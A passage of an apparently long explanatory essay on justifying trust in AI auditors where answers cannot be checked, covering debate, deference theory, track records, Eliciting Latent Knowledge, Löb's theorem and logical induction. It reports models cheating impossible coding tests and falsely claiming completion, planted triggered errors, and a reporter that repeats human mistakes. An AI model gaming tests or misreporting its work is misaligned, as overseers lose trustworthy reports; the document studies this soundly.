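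The problem may get worse as debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the system under oversight became stronger.

A critic that wins almost every debate is easy to notice, even for someone who doesn't know the right answers. If the judge's bias had let the critic win only slightly too often, Kenton and colleagues could still have detected it by comparing the verdicts with the known solutions. Developers who used debate on questions without known solutions could not make this comparison.

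## When does a good record justify trust where nothing can be checked?

Kenton and colleagues could tell whether debate was working because they had an answer key. Checking a source's answers against known ones gives it a track record, which people often rely on when they have no answers of their own. An auditor with unfamiliar methods could earn trust this way. But its successes will all be on checkable questions, those whose answers people can learn without the auditor, and people would most like its help with the questions they can't check.

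### Trusting an answer before hearing it

Before hearing a better-informed source's answer, a forecaster can expect it to be more accurate than their own, although, as the discussion of immodesty explained, they cannot expect this of a rival's stated number that they disagree with. Suppose someone is 70% confident of rain, which gives their forecast an expected squared error of 0.21, and is waiting for an answer from an auditor they trust. They think there is a 75% chance that the auditor will say 0.9 and a 25% chance that it will say 0.1, and that rain falls on 90% of the days when the auditor says 0.9 and on 10% of the days when it says 0.1. These opinions fit their own forecast, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Whichever answer the auditor gives, the expected squared error of adopting it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so they expect to cut their error by more than half.

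This kind of trust is hard to define in general, because the obvious rule fails for some experts. That rule, which philosophers call Reflection, is to adopt whatever opinions the expert turns out to have. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deference Done Better* why it fails when the expert is modest, meaning unsure that its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Someone who learns exactly what a modest expert thinks becomes certain that these are the expert's opinions, but the expert is not certain of this, so the person cannot adopt all of its opinions.

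Under New Reflection, a popular repair, people should adopt the opinions the expert would have if it too learned that it was the expert. This rule is too weak, as an example shows. Suppose a coin has landed, and the expert always gives a probability of only 20% to the side that is up. If the expert learned which opinions the expert has, it could work out how the coin landed, so its corrected opinion would be right. A person who thinks heads and tails are equally likely can therefore satisfy New Reflection even though they know that the expert would lose every bet it made for them.

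Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for every possible decision, to let the expert's opinions settle it instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number t,

my estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

They also prove that it is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own by every strictly proper measure. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof of the link with accuracy.

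It matters that the condition covers every such measure. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a person is 40% confident that an AI system is safe. They expect an auditor to put the probability at either 90% or 40%, with equal chance. They believe the system is safe in 80% of the cases where the auditor says 90%, and in none where it says 40%. The person expects a squared error of 0.165 from the auditor and 0.24 from their own opinion, so the auditor is more accurate by that measure. But suppose deploying a system is worthwhile only if it is at least 85% likely to be safe. The auditor would approve half the systems, and only 80% of those would be safe. The person would do better to deploy nothing than to let the auditor decide.

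None of these conditions concerns how the expert reasons. Earlier work often assumed that all candidate experts started from the same probabilities and differed only in their evidence. Dorst and colleagues drop this assumption, which they say is wrong if the expert is, for example, the smartest person in the room. Total Trust does restrict what an expert may think about itself. An expert who is certain of something must also be certain that the expert is certain of it. But an auditor that reasons differently from people can meet this requirement just as well as one that reasons as they do.

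People can also trust a source about some questions and not others. Dorst and colleagues note that we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Their result about accuracy holds separately for each quantity, so trusting an auditor's estimate of one quantity doesn't imply trusting its estimate of another. The theory also takes a person's initial opinions as given. In the rain example, the person already believed that when the auditor gave a probability of 0.9, it would rain nine times in ten, and they need some reason to believe that.

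### Planes, reactors and free jazz

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks how a novice could find such a reason. Suppose two climatologists recommend very different policies, each citing studies that the novice cannot assess. How well each one debates is an unreliable sign of knowledge. Alvin Goldman, whose account Nguyen builds on, thought the most promising evidence was each expert's track record. Novices can sometimes assess a record because a claim that only experts can judge today may become easy for anyone to judge later. For example, few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day.

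Nguyen calls a field obvious if it produces results that an average adult can assess, and subtle if it does not. Car repair is obvious, because the owner can tell whether the car starts. Aeronautical engineering is obvious as a whole, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash, even though few passengers could check an engineer's calculations. That record gives passengers a reason to trust the licences and peer review that engineers use to assess one another.

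Nguyen describes how people can assess even a subtle field like particle physics through what Philip Kitcher called indirect calibration. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works, so a working reactor is evidence for the physics. People could calibrate an AI auditor in the same way if engineers used its verdicts in designs that either work or fail. However, a working reactor supports only the physics its design depends on, and doesn't test a physicist's views on the origin of the universe.

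Some fields may be both subtle and isolated, with no test that outsiders can use and no link to a field that has one. Nguyen calls these fields cognitive islands, where only experts can recognise other experts. He thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples. An immoral person would not recognise good moral advice, and someone unfamiliar with free jazz may suspect the whole field of fraud. No other field seems to depend on the results of morality or aesthetics.

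A field can also stop being an island if outsiders gain a way to check its work. Nguyen gives number theory as a plausible example of a subtle field, because an outsider cannot tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. But someone who trusts Lean's kernel can now tell them apart without understanding either. Other fields are not islands but are still hard to check. Nguyen mentions high-end finance before the mortgage crash, where outsiders could in principle have checked the experts but for a time found it very difficult.

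Ethics may be less isolated than it looks, because moral arguments often contain factual claims. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely about advanced AI, cites people who opposed letting women into certain professions by claiming that women would not want to enter them. History has tested that claim. But under Kitcher's method, particle physics earns trust because reactors depend on it, and in Shulman's example the dependence is reversed, since the moral conclusion rests on the factual claim. An auditor that gets the facts right therefore deserves trust about that part of a moral argument, but its record on the facts does not show whether it weighs them correctly.

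Nguyen thinks experts can still help on an island. Someone with fairly good moral judgment can choose a good adviser, but someone with bad judgment will probably choose a bad one and end up with worse judgment.

### Forecasts that events can score

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, and AI systems now have a strong forecasting record. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, as AFP reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) calls a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

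People can accept these results without endorsing the bots' reasoning, because events settle the questions. This is the clearest case in which people can have good grounds for trusting a reasoner they do not understand. But the record still falls short of what Dorst and colleagues require, because a good average score is compatible with overconfidence at the threshold on which a decision depends, as with the auditor that was right 80% of the time when it was 90% confident. To rule that out, people would have to check separately how often events happened when the bots gave them a 90% chance, an 80% chance and so on.

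Forecasting contests also favour questions that resolve within months, so a good record in them is weaker evidence about the next thirty years. Experts in long-term political forecasting, stock brokerage and clinical psychiatry generally do no better than novices. According to Bach, in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, researchers agree that this is because experts in these fields lack suitable feedback during training. A growing number of philosophers infer that their own profession has the same problem, so an expert's philosophical intuitions deserve no more credence than a beginner's. Bach disputes this. But if those philosophers are right, a lack of checks prevents outsiders from recognising expertise and may also prevent it from developing, in an AI system as much as in a person.

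### Shulman's proposal

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman proposed testing rules of reasoning instead of individual answers, so that a record on checkable questions might justify trust where answers can't be checked. A rule might require an AI to state its hypotheses before looking at the data, or to ask whether it would accept the same argument if the political parties' positions were reversed. Developers can already train a model to follow principles written in ordinary language, using another model to judge whether each response complies. They could therefore train AIs to follow different rules and measure how each rule affects accuracy on checkable questions.

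Shulman would then choose the rules that work best, keeping the set as small and simple as possible, because a huge set could pass every test just by listing the right answers. To see whether the rules are robust, developers would also train an AI to deceive people without breaking any of the rules. An AI that could lie only by breaking a rule would be much easier to catch. Finally, AIs that follow the rules that pass these tests would take on harder subjects, including philosophy.

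Shulman gives some evidence that changing a rule can greatly improve results. He says that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate. Some journals now offer registered reports, accepting a study based on its plan and committing to publish whatever it finds. Shulman says that these replicate about as often as they should. He also mentions correcting for multiple hypotheses, the remedy for the twenty gene tests. In such cases, people can detect an error in a method from its record, without first agreeing on what was wrong.

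In July 2026 Bentham's Bulldog described "the Carl plan" as arguably the most promising way to get AIs that can do philosophy. Under this plan, developers train several superintelligent AIs under different "epistemic constitutions". These might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they prefer intuitions about cases or about general principles, and how they trade simplicity against fit with the data. People then take the AI whose constitution does best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask it the questions whose answers they cannot check. They could also combine the views of several AIs with good constitutions, in case one has a flaw that the others lack.

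Bentham's Bulldog would have people trust the winner's answers, while admitting that the plan might not work. Shulman claims only that extending well-tested rules to difficult subjects would probably be much better than how people approach them now. This claim is easier to defend, because an auditor that has learned not to favour convenient conclusions in economics will probably bring a useful habit to ethics, even if it lacks other things that ethics requires.

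### What a perfect record leaves open

Suppose an auditor answers 300 checkable questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. People can therefore be 95% confident, in the statistical sense, that its error rate is below about 1%. For the same confidence that it errs less than once in a million questions, it would have to answer about three million without a mistake.

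A good record is weaker evidence when the AI was chosen as the best of many candidates. If developers test 100 AIs on 300 questions, and each AI has an error rate of 1%, about five will get perfect scores by luck. This is the same problem as with the twenty genes, and the Bonferroni correction helps here too. After the correction, a perfect score shows only that the winner's error rate is below about 2.5%. Developers could also test the winner on fresh questions.

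These calculations assume that the 300 questions are a random sample of the ones people care about. If they all come from physics and forecasting, the result applies only to those fields, and the bound for ethics is still 100%.

Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle shows why a longer record would not help. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue have the same perfect record. But they make different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2030 or later.

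In the same way, an auditor could use one method on every question that people can check and another on the rest. Shulman's preference for simple rules seems to exclude this, because the auditor would need an extra rule for when to switch. Goodman replied that simplicity depends on the language. Let "bleen" mean blue if first examined before 2030 and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the complicated word, since it means grue if first examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Goodman thought people prefer "green" because they have used it in many past predictions. If so, people who choose the more natural of two methods with equal records are relying on their own habits of reasoning, even though the record was supposed to make that unnecessary.

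Few people worry about grue emeralds, but constitutions can also diverge without artificial rules. Suppose two AIs are identical except that one gives moral intuitions a lot of weight and the other gives them very little. They get the same scores in mathematics and physics, where questions do not involve moral intuitions, but they give opposite verdicts on the pig experiment. No number of further physics questions would reveal the difference.

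Suppose instead that each constitution sets a single weight for intuitions of every kind. The contest might then favour a low weight because intuitions about physics are often wrong. For example, many people expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving. But philosophers disagree about whether such errors are a reason to distrust intuitions about suffering, and the contest would have settled that question by accident.

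Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the right way to reason may differ between the two kinds of question, but argues that the plan comes about as close as people can get. One reader on Forethought's site replied that, besides extrapolating from the record, people can look for relevant differences between the two kinds of question, adjust for them, and ask whether an AI's rules of reasoning seem plausible in their own right. This is sensible advice, but people would still be judging the rules by their own standards, so an error common to all human methods could remain after the adjustment.

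### Saying what people would conclude

An AI system may have a particular reason to behave differently where people cannot check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and it can model events there in far more detail than people can. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal states could register the theft even though the footage looks normal.

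Developers therefore train a "reporter" to read these internal states and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they think they know the answer. This training might produce a reporter that describes what the AI's internal states represent, or one that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers whenever people would judge the footage correctly. In the photograph case, the first reports a theft and the second reports that the diamond is still there.

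Choosing the reporter with the better record may mean choosing the one that repeats people's mistakes. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and mislabel ten because the footage fooled them. The reporter that reports what the AI knows will agree with 990 of the labels, while the one that predicts people's conclusions will agree with all 1,000.

Developers could investigate some cases more thoroughly to catch a reporter that imitates a casual viewer. But a reporter that imitates a careful investigator would pass this check, because it would be wrong only where the investigator is wrong too.

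An auditor could fail in the same way. It might have discovered a fault in a method that everyone uses, yet have learned to give the verdict that a careful person would give. Its record would be excellent, but it would be no more useful for finding such faults than an auditor that uses the same methods as people, however strange its internal reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that an AI's internal states can reveal more than its answers do. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They also trained simple classifiers to extract the right answer from the models' internal states. The best method closed 89% of the performance gap between contexts where the models answered truthfully and contexts where they did not. On questions harder than those used to train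 the classifiers, it closed 75%. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, so they could tell when the classifiers were working.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Other experiments test whether training on easy questions improves performance on hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues used questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level subjects. Models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Those models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, but the finding suggests that people may be able to improve an AI without supervising its hardest work.

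Honesty may carry over less well than skill. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models' tendency to cheat or oversell their work seems to get worse as tasks become harder. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. A record of tasks that a model could complete would not have predicted these figures. An auditor might likewise invent a verdict on a question it cannot answer, and people who could not answer it either would have trouble noticing.

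Both kinds of evidence come from hard questions that researchers could check. Hase and colleagues had an answer key for the college questions, and the researchers who set the impossible tasks knew that nobody could complete them. A question can be hard and still checkable, so success on hard questions does not show that an ability extends to ones nobody can check.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why this gap is hard to close. They distinguish a true task, which developers want an AI to perform, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An AI that learned the proxy might come to understand what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the AI will learn to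 predict the results of bad tests. Developers cannot measure how well skill at the proxy carries over to the true task unless they can evaluate the true task, and if they could do that reliably, they would need the proxy less.

Training seems to improve models' performance on some fuzzy tasks. Models write well, for instance, although good writing has no formal definition. Bowkis and colleagues do not think this shows that skills spread from checkable to uncheckable work. People can recognise good writing, so developers could train models on human feedback directly.

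They describe two ways to validate a proxy. Developers could understand generalisation well enough to predict when a skill will carry over, or they could find better ways to evaluate the true task, perhaps with methods such as debate. Neither approach is ready, so in the meantime they suggest experiments on substitute tasks, such as those that experts can check but novices cannot. The novices represent people overseeing a superhuman AI, and the experts check whether the novices' trust was justified. These experiments can show whether trust carries over from tasks novices can check to tasks only experts can check, but they don't test whether it carries over to tasks that no expert can check.

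Once an auditor has a good record, testing it on more checkable questions of the same kind adds very little reason to trust it on uncheckable ones. Greater confidence that its method carries over can add much more. As a rough calculation, suppose an auditor is right on 99% of checkable yes-or-no questions. People think there is a 70% chance that its method works equally well on uncheckable questions, and that otherwise it will do no better than a coin toss on them. They should expect it to be right on about 84% of the uncheckable questions. If further testing showed that it was right on 99.9% of the checkable ones, that figure would rise only to about 85%. If people instead became 90% confident that the method carries over, it would rise to 94%. All these figures would be lower if the method could fail through a systematic error, because the auditor could then do much worse than a coin toss.

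### Questions that become checkable later

The most useful additions to the record would be questions that nobody could check when the auditor answered them. Shulman suggests giving an AI only the information available in 1900 and seeing whether it could forecast quantum mechanics or modern AI. Like philosophical questions, these could not be settled by the evidence at the time, but people now know the answers. If an AI's rules of reasoning led it to the right conclusions, that would show the rules work beyond the easy cases.

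The test is hard to run. A model that has read modern books already knows about quantum mechanics, so developers would have to exclude everything written after 1900 from its training. History also supplies few independent examples. Shulman points out that correcting an AI's forecasts about quantum mechanics partly gives away the answer to a question about nuclear weapons. Developers could collect millions of independent predictions about individuals' romantic lives, but those would reveal much less about how an AI handles a scientific revolution.

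Developers could also ask auditors questions now that are likely to be settled later, and keep the answers. If they had asked several AIs in 2025 how likely the 3SUM assumption was to be true, they could have scored the replies in October 2026. Computer scientists then had only decades of failed attempts to go on, so their position in 2025 was closer to an ethics committee's than to that of someone marking an arithmetic test. A few hundred such questions from different fields would be much better evidence about transfer than another few thousand from a forecasting contest.

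Even so, the questions that get settled are not a random sample of those that are open. A mathematical conjecture may stay open for decades and then be settled by a five-page proof. But nobody knows what would count as settling how much a pig's suffering matters, so people might never be able to score an auditor's answer to that question.

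## Can a formal system justify trust in a stronger one?

If nobody can score an auditor's answers, people might instead try to prove that its method reaches only true conclusions. Logicians have studied an idealised version of this problem since the 1930s. They treat a method as a formal system, which is a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Trusting a system means accepting whatever it proves, and a system is sound if everything it proves is true. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction for the whole numbers.

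### What a system can prove about itself

The sentences of PA are about numbers, but anyone can code a proof as a number, much as a computer stores text. PA therefore has a sentence, Prov(P), that is true exactly when PA proves P. In standard logic an inconsistent system proves everything, so this sentence states that PA is consistent:

Con = ¬Prov(0 = 1)

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con. The same holds for any consistent system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. The proof uses a sentence G that is true exactly when PA does not prove G. If PA proved G, it would also prove Prov(G), since checking a proof is simple arithmetic, and Prov(G) contradicts G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. This argument is simple enough to carry out in PA, so PA proves "if Con, then G". If PA also proved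 Con, it would prove G and so be inconsistent.

Now suppose PA could prove "whatever PA proves is true" for every sentence. One case would be

Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1

If Peano arithmetic (PA) proved the statement "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove its own consistency. PA already proves that 0 is not 1, and together these imply that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which is the consistency statement Con. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent.

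Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the limit applies to far more than this one case:

if PA proves Prov(P) → P, then PA proves P

PA can thus prove that its proofs of P are trustworthy only if it can prove P anyway. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) remark in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that Löb's theorem is Gödel's in another form. To see why, suppose PA proves Prov(P) → P, and add ¬P as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA does not prove P, which is equivalent to saying that adding ¬P to PA creates no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding ¬P leads to a contradiction, PA proves P.

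A system's proof of its own soundness is poor evidence, as when you ask a crystal ball whether it is reliable and it answers "Yes". For systems of this kind, such a proof shows that the system is unsound, because only an inconsistent one can produce it.

### Adding soundness as an axiom

Most people who use PA believe that it is sound. Their reason is that its axioms are true and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so every theorem must be true. PA cannot reproduce this argument, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, as Alfred Tarski proved. But people can add the conclusion to PA as a set of new axioms, which logicians call a reflection principle. For a system T, local reflection adds the following for each sentence P:

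Prov_T(P) → P

Uniform reflection adds a stronger axiom for each formula φ(x):

for every number x, Prov_T(φ(x)) → φ(x)

The difference matters because a system can prove every case of a general claim without proving the claim itself. Let φ(x) be "x does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". PA proves φ(x) for each number x. If x codes no such proof, a routine check establishes this in PA. If x does code one, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(x). PA also proves that it proves every case. Uniform reflection then yields the general claim, which is Con.

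Adding a reflection principle to Peano arithmetic (PA) gives a stronger system that proves PA sound. The stronger system does not prove itself sound, so anyone who wants that assurance has to add another reflection principle, and each new system has the same limitation.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, carried out one such step in software. They used the logic of HOL4, a proof checker like Lean, to describe a copy of that logic, then showed that whatever is provable in the copy is true outside it. They had to assume that there is an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. The copy cannot use the same assumption to trust a further copy, so for repeated steps they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

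### Does accepting a system commit anyone to its soundness?

It seems odd to rely on PA while declining to call it sound. Solomon Feferman thought that people who accept a system implicitly accept more than it proves, and that reflection principles make this explicit. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive the commitment from two assumptions that look weaker. The first is roughly that if two systems can be shown to have the same theorems, accepting either brings the same commitments. The second is that if it can be shown that every numerical case of a formula is an axiom of a system, anyone who accepts the system is committed to the general claim.

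Together, the two assumptions take a person who accepts PA beyond what PA proves, though neither does so alone. PA proves every sentence of the form "x does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1", so making all these sentences axioms changes neither its theorems nor, by the first assumption, anyone's commitments. But every case is now an axiom, so by the second assumption the person is committed to the general claim that PA is consistent. Similar reasoning with other formulas gives all of uniform reflection. The person can then repeat the argument for the enlarged system.

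A critic might reject the second assumption for axioms added in this way, since the person accepted each of them only as a consequence of the old ones. Some people, such as finitists, who refuse to treat the numbers as a completed infinite whole, also have a principled reason to stop. William Tait argued in 1981 that finitists can prove exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic, a system weaker than PA. If Tait is right, a finitist can see that any given theorem of that system is true, but seeing that all of them are true would take reasoning that finitists do not accept. The philosopher Walter Dean has used such cases to argue that someone can accept a system without being committed to its soundness.

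Both sides may be right about different people. Someone who accepts PA because its axioms seem true of the numbers also has a reason to believe PA is sound, while someone who accepts its theorems one at a time, on their merits, does not. Similarly, an ethics committee that has examined and endorsed each of a hundred verdicts from an auditor has not committed itself to endorsing the next one without examining it.

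### Repeating the step

Alan Turing asked in 1939 how far people could get by repeatedly adding reflection. The sequence starts with T₀, which is PA. T₁ adds reflection for T₀, T₂ adds reflection for T₁, and so on. T_ω combines all these systems, where ω marks the first position after all the whole numbers. The next system adds reflection for T_ω, and the sequence continues.

Turing proved that if every number passes a given mechanical check, some version of the sequence proves that fact by position ω + 1. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every number passes such a check.

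T_ω has more than one version because it has infinitely many ingredients, which different programs can list in different ways. Turing exploited this choice of program. Suppose S is the collected system and S⁺ is S with reflection added. Before listing the nth ingredient, Turing's program checks the claim for all numbers up to n. If it finds no counterexample, it supplies the ordinary Tₙ. If it finds one, it supplies S⁺ itself. (A standard technique allows a program to refer to its own output in this way.) The claim can then be proved within S⁺. If it had a counterexample, S would contain S⁺ and would therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem S would be inconsistent. But S⁺ includes the assumption that S is sound, so the claim has no counterexample.

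The same proof would work for a false claim. Take Fermat's conjecture that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime, which fails at n = 5. The program finds the failure and inserts S⁺ into S. This makes S⁺ inconsistent, so S⁺ proves the conjecture. To know that the program lists the harmless sequence rather than the disastrous one, a person must already know whether the claim is true. Before November 2026, mathematicians could have written such a program for the Riemann hypothesis, but it would have given them no reason to believe the hypothesis.

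Turing conjectured that longer sequences would reach every truth of arithmetic. Feferman showed in 1962 that this is false for local reflection but true for uniform reflection. Pakhomov and colleagues give simpler proofs and work out how long the sequences must be. Claims that alternate more often between "for every number" and "there is a number" can need longer sequences. Feferman's proof has the same catch as Turing's, but its programs are far more intricate. No single program can reach all the truths, because it would then amount to a consistent list of axioms that settles all of arithmetic, which Gödel's first theorem rules out. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that some ways of continuing the sequence are complete, but that none can be defined even by quite powerful kinds of definition. Feferman stressed that this limits what we can conclude about knowledge from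 his theorem.

If people keep to natural descriptions of the sequence, each step brings a real but limited gain, and the number of steps is a meaningful measure of a system's strength. But no theorem specifies which descriptions are natural, so people have to judge that themselves.

### Approving a successor

An AI system that designs its own replacement would face the same limit. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presents work from 2013 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which repeat like identical tiles across a floor. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in a system T that the action is safe, and it considers building a faster successor that will follow the same rule. The agent cannot foresee what the successor will do, because the successor is meant to think of things the agent would not. So the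 agent has to reason generally that any action the successor takes will be safe, because the successor will act only on a proof in T that the action is safe.

The last step has the form Prov_T(P) → P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only if it already proves P. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and it prevents an agent of this kind from approving even an exact copy of itself.

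The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system if T proves that system sound. An agent that starts with T₅ in Turing's sequence can hand over to one that uses T₄, which can hand over to one that uses T₃, but after five replacements the agent uses PA, and the sequence has no weaker system for a successor to use. People usually want a successor that can prove more than its predecessor.

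*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about much more intelligent versions of itself. They doubted that real agents would act only on formal proofs, but considered formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. Several partial solutions work within this model, but each involves a trade-off.

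One of them, Marcello's waterfall, allows an unending chain of agents in which each trusts the next. But an agent that trusts its successors completely may never act. Suppose it must eventually press a button. It proves that its successor will press it, so it doesn't, and the successor reasons the same way. Another approach, model polymorphism, avoids both this procrastination paradox and the original obstacle. However, *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, explains that such an agent can trust a copy of itself about future decisions but not about the one it faces now.

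The same summary describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem and records the result in a notebook. A week later it reads the note and can infer that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver proposed letting an agent that knows a statement is provable act as if it knew the statement, without letting it derive the statement. This solves the notebook problem but not the problem of approving a successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) argues that the second problem is harder because the first agent must affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make. One remedy is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to prove theorems.

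An auditor is closer to the assistant than to the successor, since people can decide what to do about each verdict. If the auditor gives them a whole proof, they can check the steps and accept the conclusion by their own rules. If it reports only that it has found a proof, they have to assume that its system is sound, like the agent with the notebook.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which considers language models that improve themselves, still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor and accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead.

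### Trusting one's later beliefs

An agent that needs only high confidence, not proof, can avoid Löb's theorem. It can expect 1% of its successor's judgements to be wrong without contradicting itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and try to build on it. They define trust as not wanting to modify another agent when given the chance, and prove two basic results about agents that keep their own decision rule. In the first, the agent settles its whole plan in a single calculation, so there is no separate later decision for it to trust. In the second, the agent decides case by case, but the proof assumes that its separate decisions will fit together well. They admit that this agent trusts itself only because of an unjustified assumption that its decisions are good. They list people's trust in AI systems as a possible application,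 though the results are still far from giving practical advice.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a more developed theory of self-trust. It describes a reasoner designed to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. The reasoner resembles a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps producing theorems. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from its prices. For example, if a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of those three outcomes must eventually add up to about $1, or a trader could keep profiting from the gap.

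They describe an algorithm that satisfies this condition, and prove that any logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. In simplified form, for a statement φ and a probability p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p

Suppose the reasoner now gives a statement a 50% chance. If it supposes that it will later give the statement more than a 90% chance, it must, under that supposition, give the statement at least about a 90% chance. This requirement has nearly the same form as Total Trust, Dorst and colleagues' proposed condition for deferring to an expert, with the reasoner's later self as the expert.

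The word "about" is essential because exact self-trust fails for some statements. Let φ be the statement "my later probability for φ is at most 50%". Supposing that the later probability is above 50%, φ is certainly false, so its probability is 0, not 50%. The theorem avoids this problem by giving the earlier reasoner only limited-precision access to the later belief. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contrasts the result with the statement that whatever a system proves is true, which Gödel's theorem prevents the system from proving about itself. The weaker self-trust is possible because it tolerates small errors.

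The theorem also leaves out most of what an auditor's users would need. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. Someone could replace all of a logical inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day with nonsense, and it would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical, and the algorithm does not make decisions. The theorem concerns a later stage of the same process, not a reasoner with different methods. The traders' profits and losses depend on a fixed set of axioms. If those axioms neither prove nor disprove a statement, the reasoner learns to stay uncertain about it, but nothing ever settles whether its probability was good.

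### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem from the first section rules out a human-level reasoner that is both accurate (never wrong when it doesn't abstain) and trusted (assumed to be accurate). They call a system human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

One of their tasks is to decide whether a computer program always stops. For any AI system A, they construct a program that takes two inputs, another program P and a record of A examining P. It works as follows:

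1. Check that the record shows a possible run of A on P. If not, stop.
2. If A's verdict in the record is anything other than "P always stops", stop.
3. Otherwise, run P on these same two inputs, and output something different from what P outputs.

Suppose A is accurate. The program reaches the third step only if A has declared that P always stops, and in that case P does stop, so the program always stops too. But A can never declare this. If it did, someone could give the program a copy of itself and the record of that verdict. The program would then have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. In practice it would keep calling itself for ever, and A's verdict would be false. People who trust A can therefore prove that the program always stops, while A, being accurate, has to abstain.

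Weaker versions hold without perfect accuracy or unlimited time. Suppose a system answers "stops" with a probability within 0.25 of the program's true chance of stopping, and always finishes its own work. There is still a program that provably stops with at least 99% probability, but on which the system always abstains. And for any number of steps, there is a program with a short proof that it runs for more than that many, although an accurate system has to run for nearly as long before it can give that answer.

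Unlike A, people are allowed to assume that A is accurate. They need no deeper insight, since A could work through the same argument and report that the program stops if A is accurate. If developers add that assumption, they create a new system, and the construction yields a new program that defeats it, as Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge. The same is true of PA and its reflection principles. People are not exempt either, because they cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound, and their proof establishes nothing if their trust in A is misplaced.

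The theorem is also a worst-case result. An accurate, trusted auditor could handle almost every question people would think to ask, and the programs that defeat it refer to the auditor itself. The theorem therefore gives people little reason to expect such an auditor to do badly on their own questions, but it does show that the auditor cannot prove that it deserves their trust.

### When the new system rejects an old rule

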